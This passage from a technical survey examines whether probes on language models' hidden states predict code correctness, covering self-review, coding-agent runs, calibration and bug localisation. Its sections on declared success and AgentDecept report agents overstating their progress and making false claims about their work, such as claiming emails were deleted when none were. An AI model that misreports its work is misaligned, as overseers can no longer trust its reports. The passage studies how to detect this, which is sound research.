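| BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

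The probe's largest leads over the model's review of its own code, 12 and 16 points, were on programs in the language the probe was trained on. In a new language, the lead shrank to 3 points for Qwen3-Coder, which was not statistically significant, and disappeared for gpt-oss. When the probe was tested on a different benchmark from the one it was trained on, the model's review worked better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the other.

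Pooled AUCs also favour the probe because it learns in training which tasks the model tends to fail. For Qwen3-Coder, the model's probability of answering "yes" was the best method for within-task comparisons in a new language, with an AUC of 0.63. Only gpt-oss's trained probes, tested on familiar data, were clearly better at within-task comparisons.

The models' verdicts were worse than their probabilities suggest, because the 50% cutoff was wrong. On LiveCodeBench, 80% of gpt-oss's programs passed, but the model accepted only 45% of them. On BigCodeBench, 40% of Qwen3-Coder's programs passed, and the model accepted 72%. A small set of test results would be enough to correct the cutoff.

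### What the training labels contribute

Every probe in these comparisons learned from labelled programs, while the prompted models were mostly given no labelled examples. This gives the probes an advantage, which is largest when the labels come from the same benchmark as the test. In the four-way choice on BigCodeBench, a direction fitted on a different benchmark, MBPP+, picked the correct program 48% of the time for Mistral, compared with 29% for Mistral's best self-review. For the other three models, the two methods were within about 2 percentage points of each other.

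In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) observed the same thing for single lines. They had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write programs for four benchmarks and, like Klassert, counted a line as faulty if a minimal repair changed it. They then asked each model to reason about its own programs and state its confidence in every line.

The table gives AUCs for the lines that Qwen wrote. "Agreement" is how often the tokens in a line recur when the model writes five more solutions. The probe's training data included all four benchmarks for the first column of results, but excluded the one being tested for the other columns.

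| Method | All benchmarks | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Agreement | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The probe beat stated confidence by 12 points on the combined data but did not beat it on any unfamiliar benchmark. Some of the combined lead may come from recognising the benchmark, since some benchmarks have far more faulty lines than others. For GPT-4o's programs, stated confidence also matched or beat the probe on all four unfamiliar benchmarks. That is a weaker test of probing, because GPT-4o's hidden states are not public and the probe had to use Qwen's.

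On RepoCod, which consists of tasks from real software projects, agreement was the best method for both models. It requires neither training nor hidden states, but the developer has to generate five more solutions. Campos and colleagues tried a version of agreement that compares the hidden states of several solutions, but for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench it predicted which tasks the model would solve no better than chance (AUC 0.50).

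The wording of the question matters too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the confidence that models stated in two answer formats. In most comparisons with probes, researchers tried one or two prompts for self-review, but they usually searched many layers for the best probe. A similar search over prompts might raise the self-review scores.

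### Can a probe catch a wrong verdict?

A developer could use both methods, with the probe estimating when to trust the model's review. Campos and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's verdict on a program was right. In a familiar programming language, the probes' AUC was 0.76 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.77 for gpt-oss, compared with 0.64 and 0.54 when using the probability of the verdict. In a new language, the AUC fell to 0.67 for both probes.

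They also tried to find the part of the hidden state that determines the verdict. They took the state *h*(*b*) for one program and replaced its component in a small subspace with that of another program, *s*:

*h*′ = *h*(*b*) + *R* *R*ᵀ ( *h*(*s*) − *h*(*b*) )

The six columns of the matrix *R* define the subspace. Training adjusts them until the swap changes the model's verdict on *b* to the one it gave on *s*. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that used only these six coordinates kept an AUC of 0.73 in new languages, 6 points more than the ordinary probe. Restricting the probe to these coordinates did not help for gpt-oss. In some of that model's layers, the swap changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but the six coordinates hardly predicted whether the verdict was right.

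None of the methods could reliably predict wrong verdicts on a new benchmark.

A probe trained on correctness may partly pick up the model's own judgement of whether an answer is correct. Yi-Long Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on mathematics and film questions with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Correct answers are usually also the ones a model endorses, so Lu looked at correct answers that the model rejected with high confidence and wrong answers that it endorsed with high confidence.

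A direction that represents correctness should rank correct answers the model rejected above wrong answers it endorsed. Lu computed the mean difference in activations between correct and incorrect answers in one subject, then used that direction to rank the rejected correct answers and endorsed wrong answers in the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for placing them above the rejected correct ones.

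Nobody has published the same test for code. If the result holds for code, a probe would tend to miss the bugs that the model misses when asked to review its code, which are the ones a developer most needs help with. But the exceptions are a selected group, and a probe trained and tested on the same kind of programs may do better than a direction found on film questions and applied to mathematics.

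### Reasoning models

By late 2026, a developer would normally ask the model for more than a one-word verdict. For example, the review prompt in *V1* (2026) has the model trace a program by hand on test cases, including unusual ones, before rating it from 1 to 10.

Only one small test, by Campos and colleagues, directly compares such reasoning with a probe on code. They let gpt-oss-20b reason about 498 of its own programs, using a median of 1,101 tokens for each. The AUC of its "yes" probability rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the average of its accuracies on passing and failing programs rose from 62% to 68%. They note that the trained methods still do better, which is true in a familiar language, where the probe has an AUC of 0.86. But in a new language the trained methods scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the model's reasoned review would probably have matched or beaten them.

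For other kinds of questions, stated confidence is still a flawed measure of correctness, even in reasoning models. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than a measure based on token probabilities in four of seven cases. But in 14 of 16 cases, it was more closely related to whether the model would later keep its answer than to whether the answer was right.

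Probes give more realistic probabilities than the model's stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model was right only 70% of the time when it stated a confidence of 93%. The average gap between predicted and actual success was 0.093 for its stated confidence and 0.044 for a probe. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar advantage on factual questions. But using the probe to pick the best of several answers worked about as well as taking the most common answer.

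Training can also improve self-review, which would remove the probe's main advantage. *CALIBER* (2026) describes training a reasoning model to state its confidence twice. Before it starts thinking, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and after answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is correct. The two estimates correspond to a probe at the end of the prompt and one at the end of the code. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained a coding model to predict what a program will output, so that it could check its solutions against tests without running the code. Leaving the tests out of the task description made the model's solutions worse, but using them afterwards to filter the solutions recovered much of the loss.

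In all these comparisons, the model reviewed its code without running it. A coding agent can write and run tests, which gives it information that neither a probe nor a verdict uses, but its review can still be unreliable. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 incorrect programs that agents based on six models had submitted for engineering calculations. Some agents had tested only a few of the relevant cases, and others had checked general properties of the result instead of its values. For 15 of the programs, the agent made changes after its last test and submitted the program without testing it again. A probe might still help with such a review, but none of these studies compared a probe with a model that could run its own code.

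## Coding agents across many edits

A coding agent combines a language model with software that carries out the model's commands. At each step, the model writes reasoning and a command, for instance to open a file, change a line or run the tests. The software executes the command and adds the output to the text the model continues from.

Probing a coding agent is harder than probing a model that writes a single function. Unlike a single function, a repository is usually too large for the model's context. The model processes only the files it has opened, its own edits and the output of its commands, so the tests may depend on code it has never processed. The program also keeps changing, so the hidden states at steps 10 and 40 can belong to different versions, one broken and one working. The context also includes the results of any tests the agent has run, and a probe could pick up those results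 without any further information about the code.

### Decoding the state of a repository

Silva and colleagues recorded 22,714 runs of mini-swe-agent, a simple agent that works through shell commands. Two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each made up to ten attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro, with a limit of 100 steps. The median run had 52 steps and 36,000 tokens but only two edits. For Qwen on SWE-bench Verified, the median was one edit.

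The researchers saved the codebase after every edit and checked it for the four properties listed in the table below. Each label applies until the next edit. For example, if an agent edits the code at steps 12 and 30, everything it writes before step 12 gets the label of the untouched repository, and everything from step 12 to step 29 gets the label of the first edited version.

They recorded the hidden state at every fifth token the model wrote, which gave 22.4 million states. They trained separate linear probes for layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40, keeping all runs of a task in the same split. The table gives the AUC at the best layer.

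| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes all the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Fails a test that passed at the start | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Picking the best of five layers after seeing the results makes these figures slightly too high, but neighbouring layers do almost as well. The middle layers usually work best. For Qwen on SWE-Bench Pro, the AUC for predicting whether all the tests pass rises from 0.66 at layer 1 to 0.83 at layer 31, then drops to 0.78 at layer 40.

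The parsing probes are weak on SWE-bench Verified, where nearly all the programs parse, and their higher AUCs on SWE-Bench Pro may not reflect syntax errors. Nearly half of the SWE-Bench Pro labels are negative, and capable models don't break the syntax of half their programs. The check probably failed in many repositories for reasons unrelated to the agent's edits. SWE-Bench Pro also covers several programming languages, so a probe could score well by recognising the language or the project. Laguna's probe already reaches an AUC of 0.76 at layer 1. When the researchers applied the parsing probes to the other benchmark, the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.56.

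The probes for passing all the tests transferred much better. When trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, they reached an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for Qwen and 0.65 to 0.67 for Laguna, 5 to 9 points lower than probes trained and tested on the same benchmark.

Task difficulty could explain part of this, as it can for probes on single functions. Silva and colleagues had up to ten runs per task, so they could have compared runs of the same task, but they report only AUCs pooled over all tasks.

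A probe trained on an agent's activations could also use another shortcut. Every task starts from a program that fails some of the benchmark's tests, so everything the agent writes before its first edit is labeled "incorrect". Suppose half of the recorded tokens come before the first edit, and 60% of the later ones belong to passing programs. A probe that detected only whether the agent had made an edit yet would have an AUC of 0.86. The real proportions will differ, but such a probe would still transfer between benchmarks and fall to 0.50 on shuffled labels, as the real probes do. The shortcut is available for every property except parsing, and the probes for those other properties are the ones that transferred.

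A score given partway through a run can predict success because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the run is nearly over. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates these explanations. Comparing attempts at the same task rules out the first, and comparing them at the same step number also rules out the third.

Hathidara's agents worked in text-based games and a simulated web shop. In those settings, a predictor using only the step number and output length had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.86, about as high as those of Silva and colleagues' best probes. For coding agents, a comparison should also include only states after the first edit.

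### Predicting versions that do not exist yet

Silva and colleagues also asked whether the hidden states predict how later versions of the program will do. For each number of steps *k* from 0 to 50, they trained a separate probe to predict the label that would apply *k* steps later:

probeₖ( *h* at step *s* ) → label at step *s* + *k*

They left out the last 50 steps of every run, so that the probes for all values of *k* used the same hidden states. This excluded runs of fewer than 50 steps, nearly half of the total. The table gives approximate AUCs for predicting whether Laguna's program would pass all the tests.

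| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Plateau up to 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The AUC falls steeply over about the first 25 steps and then levels off slightly above chance. Silva and colleagues conclude that agents represent future programs well before writing them, and call the distance the "latent programming horizon".

Task difficulty could explain the plateau but not the steep fall, because a probe that detected easy tasks would predict success about equally well at any distance. Difficulty may have a larger effect in the full data, since the 50-step minimum probably removed many of the easy tasks that agents finish quickly.

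The fall in AUC for predictions further ahead is what one would expect if the probes detected only the state of the current program. Agents make few edits, so the program is often unchanged several steps later. Suppose half of the programs currently pass and 80% of the labels are the same ten steps later, with changes equally common in both directions. A perfect probe of the current program would then predict the label ten steps ahead with an AUC of 0.80, without any information about the coming edits. Its AUC would be lower for predictions further ahead because more edits would intervene.

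To test for anticipation, researchers could look only at moments when the program still fails, so that the current label is constant. Within the same task and at similar steps, they would compare moments that lead to a passing version *k* steps later with those that don't.

Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because agents often describe an edit before making it. If the model has just written that it will fix the date format in the parser, both its hidden states and the text will reflect that plan. Silva and colleagues define a latent representation as separate from the words the agent has written or will write. To show that one exists, a probe must outperform a classifier that reads those words.

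### A failed test in the context

The same problem arises with test results. Suppose an agent runs the tests and the output ends with "2 failed". The model's attention carries information from that line to later tokens, so a probe on those tokens' hidden states can give a low score simply because of the reported failures. Such a score would not show that the model had assessed the code independently.

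Agents normally can't run the benchmark's hidden tests, but they can run the repository's existing tests and write their own. The results of these tests overlap with the labels, probably most for regressions, because many of the tests that passed at the start are available to the agent.

Classifiers can tell a lot about a run's outcome from its text, without using hidden states. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs in which an agent claimed to have completed a task but the database showed that it hadn't. For customer-service agents, a simple word-based classifier separated these false successes from real ones with an AUC of 0.83 on new tasks. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that agents operate by writing code, a classifier detected false successes from the sequence of API calls with an AUC of 0.95.

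Silva and colleagues don't compare their probes with a text classifier. Giving a classifier the same part of each run, including the test output, would show how much the hidden states add beyond the text. Researchers could also use only the states between an edit and the next test run, when the text contains no test results for the current version of the code, though it would still contain results for earlier versions.

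Changing the test output would separate the two explanations more directly. Researchers could take a recorded run, replace a report of failed tests with one of passed tests, or the reverse, without changing the code, then run the model on the altered text and compare the probe's scores. If the score changes with the report, the probe relies on the report. If the probe still separates working from broken code when the reports are identical, the hidden states contain information that the test output does not provide. Both may well be true of a probe, and the experiment would measure how much it relies on each source.

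### When the agent declares its work finished

Agents often declare success when their code doesn't work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of what the agent did. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. Among 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated how far the task had succeeded.

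An agent's declaration of success gives limited information about its code. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests agents on long projects, agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed. Using these reports to predict which steps passed would give an AUC of about 0.61. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Mehta in which one model submitted its work in every trial but solved only 44% of them, so submission gave no information about which trials it had solved.

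A probe might help if it gave a low score to some of these false successes. Combining the agent's declaration with the probe's score gives four cases:

| | High probe score | Low probe score |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent declares success** | Both indicate that the code works | The declaration conflicts with the score |
| **Agent does not declare success** | The code may work although the agent gave up or ran out of steps | Both indicate failure |

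The hidden tests then determine whether the agent or the probe was right. If the agent declares success and the probe's score is high but the tests fail, both have missed the bug. This could be common, because a probe trained on correctness may partly track the model's own assessment of its answer, as Lu's experiments with mathematics and film questions suggest.

When an agent declares success despite a low probe score and failing tests, it doesn't necessarily "know" that its code is broken. The low score could also come from a failed test reported in the text, a hard task or probe error. The agent may also declare success without having judged its work. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reports that agents in simulated physical environments sometimes declare success after making no progress at all, but its tests can't show whether those agents misjudged their progress or end every run that way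 out of habit.

Training could create such a habit. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents to review collections of files. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the files claimed their review was complete about as often as agents that had read nearly all of them. The paper suggests, as one possible explanation, that training rewards agents for appearing to finish, but it doesn't test this.

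To study the four cases, researchers would have to read the hidden state just before the agent writes its declaration, because a state read after the words "all tests pass" would reflect the claim as well as the code. The agent would also need a clear way to report failure instead of submitting its work. The researchers would then run the hidden tests on the exact version the agent submitted, and note which test results the agent had seen and whether it had changed the code since.

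The main comparison should include only runs in which the agent declared success. Suppose an agent admits failure in 40 of 100 runs and declares success in the other 60, half of which pass. A probe that detected only whether the agent was about to admit failure would have an AUC of 0.79 over all 100 runs, but 0.50 over the 60 declared successes, where a developer needs help. The main comparison should also be between runs of the same task.

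No research paper appears to have made this comparison, so the evidence on declared success is indirect. The closest study, *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026), tested three older models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on Bash, SQL and Python tasks, allowing up to ten turns per task. It averaged each run's last-layer hidden states at the ends of the agent's commands, compressed the average to 64 components with PCA and trained a linear probe on the results to predict success.

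The probe had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task type, it beat by 3 to 14 points a classifier trained on 48 features of the token probabilities. But that classifier didn't use the output of the agent's commands, so the probe's lead could come from information about error messages and results. Each model attempted each task only once, so attempts at the same task can't be compared.

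Mammen and colleagues left out the final "submit" command so that the probe couldn't rely on its wording. As a result, their study doesn't examine the moment of submission. They also didn't ask the agents how confident they were.

An agent's stated confidence would be an important baseline for a probe. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents stated their confidence at every step, and their confidence at the end of command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench predicted success with an AUC of 0.79. Mammen and colleagues used different tasks and models, so the figures don't show which method is better. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes a variant in which a separate agent built on the same model estimates the chance of success, for instance from the finished patch. This second agent need not have read the first agent's reasoning, so comparing their estimates would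 help separate the information in the patch from what the rest of the run adds.

### Probes on the agents' own reports

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined the text of agents' reports on their own work. It put agents under pressure in AppWorld tasks, for example by corrupting a file or limiting the number of queries, and used a language model to compare each agent's reports with its actions. The share of runs with a misleading report ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

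A linear probe trained to detect explicit false claims reached an AUC of 0.979 on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained such a claim. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of the neutral turns, it caught only seven of those 37 runs.

Gemini's hidden states are not public, so Zhang and colleagues ran the finished transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's hidden states instead. The result is therefore not evidence that Gemini itself made any internal judgment. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query limit, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. Any careful reader could spot that contradiction from the transcript.

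Some false claims about code are just as visible in the text. *Multi-step SWE* describes a run in which a type checker flagged 11 methods and Claude Fable 5.1 judged them acceptable. In another run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accepted a missing value where the documentation specified zero, because the previous release behaved the same way. In runs like these, a low probe score might reflect only the warning in the text.

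A different run by Claude Fable 5.1 would be a better test. The agent wrote software that lays out web pages. The software passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Only two public tests covered that type of element, compared with 22 hidden tests. No failed test in the text pointed to the mistake, so if such runs scored lower than passing runs of the same task, that would be stronger evidence that the hidden states contain information about the bug.

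Agents' behavior after a mistake suggests that they often fail to detect it. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages, and in 94.9% of the stages after a failure they did not notice the earlier error. Claude Opus 5.5 devoted about 15% of its tool calls to testing, both when the previous stage had failed and when it hadn't. The hidden states may still contain a signal of the error, but if so, it had little effect on how much the agent tested.

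### TACT: steering an agent back on course

A probe can also look for signs that a run is going badly, without judging the code. In *TACT*, Sui, Chen and colleagues (2026) study two habits that agents develop in long runs. An "overthinking" agent keeps reasoning about information it already has, and an "overacting" one keeps issuing commands without considering the latest results. They labelled individual steps as overthinking, overacting or well calibrated, and found a direction in the hidden states for each habit. These directions separated the bad steps from the calibrated ones with an AUC of about 0.9.

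That figure measures how well the directions identify the two habits, not how well they predict failing tests. An agent that reasons concisely and acts on every result can still fail tests because it misunderstood the task.

TACT uses the directions to steer the agent while it works. Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, rebuilt the method from its description and give the formulas. For a direction *d*, the method first computes how far the current hidden state *h* lies from the average *μ*, in units of the usual spread *σ*:

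*z* = *d* · (*h* − *μ*) / *σ*

It then limits *z* to a band from −*k* to *k*. The version called TACT-Cap moves any value outside the band to its edge. TACT-Gate moves it by an adjustable amount *λ*:

*z*′ = *z* + *λ* ( clip(*z*, −*k*, *k*) − *z* )

With *z* = 3 and *k* = 2, Cap gives 2. Gate gives 2.5 at *λ* = 0.5. At *λ* = 1.5 it gives 1.5, which overshoots the band's edge. The method leaves states inside the band unchanged, so it intervenes only when the agent seems to drift.

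Sui and colleagues report that steering raised the average share of tasks solved across three benchmarks by 5.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and 4.8 points for Gemma-4-26B. It also cut the number of steps needed to solve a task by up to 26%. The rebuilt version gave similar gains with Qwen3.5-27B. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
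|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0 | 28.1 |
| TACT-Cap | 62.0 | 32.6 |
| TACT-Gate | 57.0 | 30.3 |
| TACT-Cap, limit chosen at each step | 65.0 | 34.8 |
| TACT-Gate, strength chosen at each step | 63.0 | 32.6 |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the gain from Cap there is four tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500, but Luan and colleagues report only whole-percentage success rates for it. That would be unlikely with 500 tasks, so they may have used a subset of 100, in which case the gain is seven tasks. Their comparison also lacks a control with random directions.

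The last two rows come from Luan and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the steering during the run. They developed it because no single strength seemed to suit every task. When they tried TACT-Gate at five strengths on four tasks, the agent solved one task only at *λ* = 1.5, but at that strength it failed another task that it solved at three of the others. They ran each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

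It is unclear whether TACT detects trouble earlier than a reader of the transcript could, since repeated reasoning is also visible in the text. *Strained Coherence* (2026) tested a detector that uses only the text of a run. It flagged 16 of 44 runs. Of the flagged runs, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the 28 unflagged runs. But in the failing runs it flagged, the first flag came a median of 84% of the way through, too late to save much computing time. A probe that gave the same warning halfway through would be more useful.

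However, an early warning is not a reason to stop a run. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), command-line coding agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of their successful runs. A probe that detected every broken intermediate version would therefore flag many runs that later succeed.

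## Turning a probe score into a decision

A low score partway through an agent's run may only mean that the agent hasn't finished. A score for a finished program is easier to act on. A developer can use it to choose among several attempts, decide whether a program needs review, or find the faulty line.

### Ranking several attempts

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used a correctness direction to rank ten programs that the same model wrote for each task. They measured pass@rank-*k*, the share of tasks for which at least one of the *k* highest-scoring programs passes the tests, and compared it with pass@1, the pass rate when the model makes a single attempt.

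On HumanEval, the reported average improvement over pass@1 is 21.3%, compared with 17.7% for the trained ranker RankEF. On BigCodeBench, it is 51.1%, compared with 32.5% for choosing at random. These gains are relative, so a 51.1% improvement raises a pass rate of 8% to 12.1%, and a 32.5% improvement raises it to 10.6%.

The gains are large only when several of the top-ranked programs count. On HumanEval, the direction with the best average picked a passing program as its top choice in 59.5% of tasks, while a single attempt passed in 59.9%. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, using directions from the same benchmark except in the last row, which uses a direction from the synthetic tasks.

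| Benchmark and model | Single attempt | Top-ranked program | Any of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Mistral | 34.7 | 41.3 | 64.5 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder | 85.1 | 85.1 | 95.0 |
| HumanEval, Code Llama | 41.3 | 35.5 | 57.0 |
| HumanEval, OpenCoder | 78.5 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.4 | 4.9 | 16.9 |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder | 11.4 | 8.4 | 21.0 |

Five programs have more chances to pass than one, even without a ranking. If two of the ten attempts work, five random picks include at least one of them 78% of the time, so random selection also appears to improve on pass@1. Random selection is therefore a fairer baseline than pass@1, and on BigCodeBench, choosing programs with the direction solved about 14% more tasks than choosing them at random.

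Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also used different temperatures, 0.2 for the single attempts and 1.0 for the ten candidates. A higher temperature makes a model pick less probable tokens more often, so its programs are more varied but less reliable. On HumanEval, a random candidate from Qwen passed 64.5% of the time. Ranking the candidates raised the pass rate to 85.1%, the same as for a single attempt at the lower temperature.

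A developer who receives five programs still has to find out which of them works, so the ranking is most useful for deciding which program to test first. Suppose exactly one of ten attempts passes. In random order, it takes 5.5 test runs on average to reach it. With a ranking, the average is

1 + 9 × (1 − within-task AUC)

because each of the nine failing programs has a chance of 1 − AUC of ranking above the passing one. The within-task AUCs that Campos and colleagues found were at most 0.64 in a new programming language and 0.78 in a familiar one, which correspond to 4.2 and 3.0 runs. If each run took three minutes, the ranking would save four to eight minutes of machine time per task. If none of the ten attempts passes, the order makes no difference.

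### Thresholds and base rates

To flag individual programs, a developer also needs a threshold. Suppose a probe catches 50% of wrong programs and falsely flags 10% of correct ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is about 0.82. The table shows the probe's results on 1,000 programs when 300 of them are wrong and when 50 are.

| | 300 wrong programs | 50 wrong programs |
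|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs flagged | 150 | 25 |
| Correct programs flagged | 70 | 95 |
| All flagged programs | 220 | 120 |
| Share of flagged programs that are wrong | 68% | 21% |
| Share of unflagged programs that are wrong | 19% | 3% |

The probe separates wrong from correct programs equally well whether bugs are common or rare, but when they are rare, four out of five flags are false alarms. A team that switches to a better code model could therefore see more false alarms per bug, even if the new model's probe has the same AUC.

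A lower threshold catches more bugs but flags more correct programs. With the same bell curves, a threshold that catches 80% of the wrong programs also flags 33% of the correct ones. If 300 programs are wrong, the probe flags 471, and 51% of those are wrong. If 50 are wrong, it flags 354, and 11% of those are wrong.

The best threshold depends on what a review costs and what a missed bug costs. If a review reliably finds the bug, it is worthwhile when

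P(wrong) > cost of a review / cost of a missed bug

If a review takes 10 minutes and a missed bug adds 100 minutes of work later, a developer should review every program with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Even reviewing the 120 flagged programs, 95 of which were false alarms, would save time, because the reviews would take 1,200 minutes and prevent 2,500 minutes of later work.

### Calibration

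This rule works only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the programs to which it gives an 80% chance of passing do pass. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) reports that most code models' own confidence was unreliable, whether researchers took it from token probabilities or asked the models for it. GPT-3.5's confidence became more reliable in a code-completion task when researchers gave it related examples.

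A logistic regression probe is usually fairly well calibrated on data like its training data, but a change in the failure rate can spoil this. Suppose 30% of the training programs were wrong, but only 5% of a new model's programs are. If the scores within each group stay the same, the odds that a program is wrong change by a constant factor:

new odds = old odds × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.30 / 0.70) = old odds × 0.12

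If a program has a 50% chance of being wrong according to the probe (odds of 1), its odds are now 0.12, which is a true chance of 11%.

The usual remedy is Platt scaling, which converts a raw score *s* into a new probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* · *s* + *b*))

A small set of labelled programs is enough to fit the two numbers *a* and *b*. Rescaling with a positive *a* keeps the programs in the same order, so it can't improve a probe's poor ranking.

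One measure of calibration, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. If 30% of programs are wrong, always predicting 30% gives a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over that constant prediction:

skill = 1 − Brier score / Brier score of the constant prediction

A probe with a Brier score of 0.168 would have a skill of 0.2. A perfect probe would have a skill of 1, and a negative value means the constant prediction was better.

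Another common measure, expected calibration error, groups similar predictions and compares each group's average prediction with the actual frequency of bugs. It can mislead on its own, because a probe that always predicts the base rate has an error of zero but is useless for deciding which programs to review.

*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* applies these measures to single lines of code. Gros and Devanbu's probe compresses each token's hidden state to 32 numbers, takes the maximum of each number across the line's tokens, and feeds the results to a logistic regression. They trained the probe jointly to score tokens, lines and whole programs. The table gives its Brier skill score for lines, before and after Platt scaling. "Agreement" again means how often the tokens recur in five more solutions.

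| Method | GPT-4o's code: before | After | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's code: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | −1.18 | 0.01 |
| Agreement | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | −0.18 | 0.17 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Only the probes had clearly positive skill without rescaling. But they were trained on labelled programs from the same benchmarks, which also gave them information about how often lines are wrong. Rescaling gave the other methods some of the same information, and the gap between stated confidence and the larger probe on GPT-4o's code shrank from 0.34 to 0.05.

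On unfamiliar benchmarks, the larger probe's skill on Qwen's code was between −0.15 and 0.20 before rescaling. On RepoCod, the benchmark of real software projects, rescaling raised it only from −0.15 to 0.01, compared with 0.13 for agreement. RepoCod's labels are also less precise. When no model could repair a RepoCod program, Gros and Devanbu compared it with the reference solution, and this comparison marked about two thirds of the program's tokens as wrong. More than half of the RepoCod repairs came from such comparisons.

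How the score is displayed also matters. In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues report that 153 professional developers tended to prefer colour-coded indicators in their code editor to numbers. Someone still has to choose the probability at which a line turns red.

### Finding the faulty line

Gros and Devanbu's probe requires training programs in which the wrong lines are labeled. Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025), in *Where's the Bug?*, avoid this requirement with the Bug Attention Probe, which is trained only on labels for whether a whole program has a bug.

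The probe adds one trainable transformer layer on top of a frozen model's hidden states. To classify the program, the layer's attention mechanism collects information from all the tokens, giving each one a weight. The weights add up to one. Training rewards correct classification, so the probe should learn to give high weights to the tokens that reveal whether there is a bug. Stein and colleagues assume that these are often the faulty tokens themselves. With *M* attention heads, the score of a line is

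score(line) = Σₜ (1/*M*) Σₘ *a*ₘ(*t*)

where *t* runs over the tokens in the line and *a*ₘ(*t*) is the weight that head *m* gives to token *t*. The line with the highest score is the probe's first guess.

Ranking lines by their total attention weight can point to the wrong line, because a token's hidden state also contains information from earlier lines. The probe could classify the program correctly by attending to a later line where the bug's effect is easier to detect. Adding up weights also favours long lines. If every token had the same weight, the longest line would rank first. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that always picks the longest line.

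The main test uses Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. Stein and colleagues trained the probe on Llama 3.2 11B's hidden states for about 370 faulty methods and as many correct ones. They tested it on held-out methods and on 437 newer bugs. The table gives the percentage of methods for which the top-ranked line, or one of the top five, was faulty.

| Method | Original bugs: top line | Newer bugs: top line | Newer bugs: top five |
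|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.4 | 16.6 | 51.2 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 24.9 | 18.1 | 57.9 |
| Prompted Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9 | 21.5 | 52.8 |
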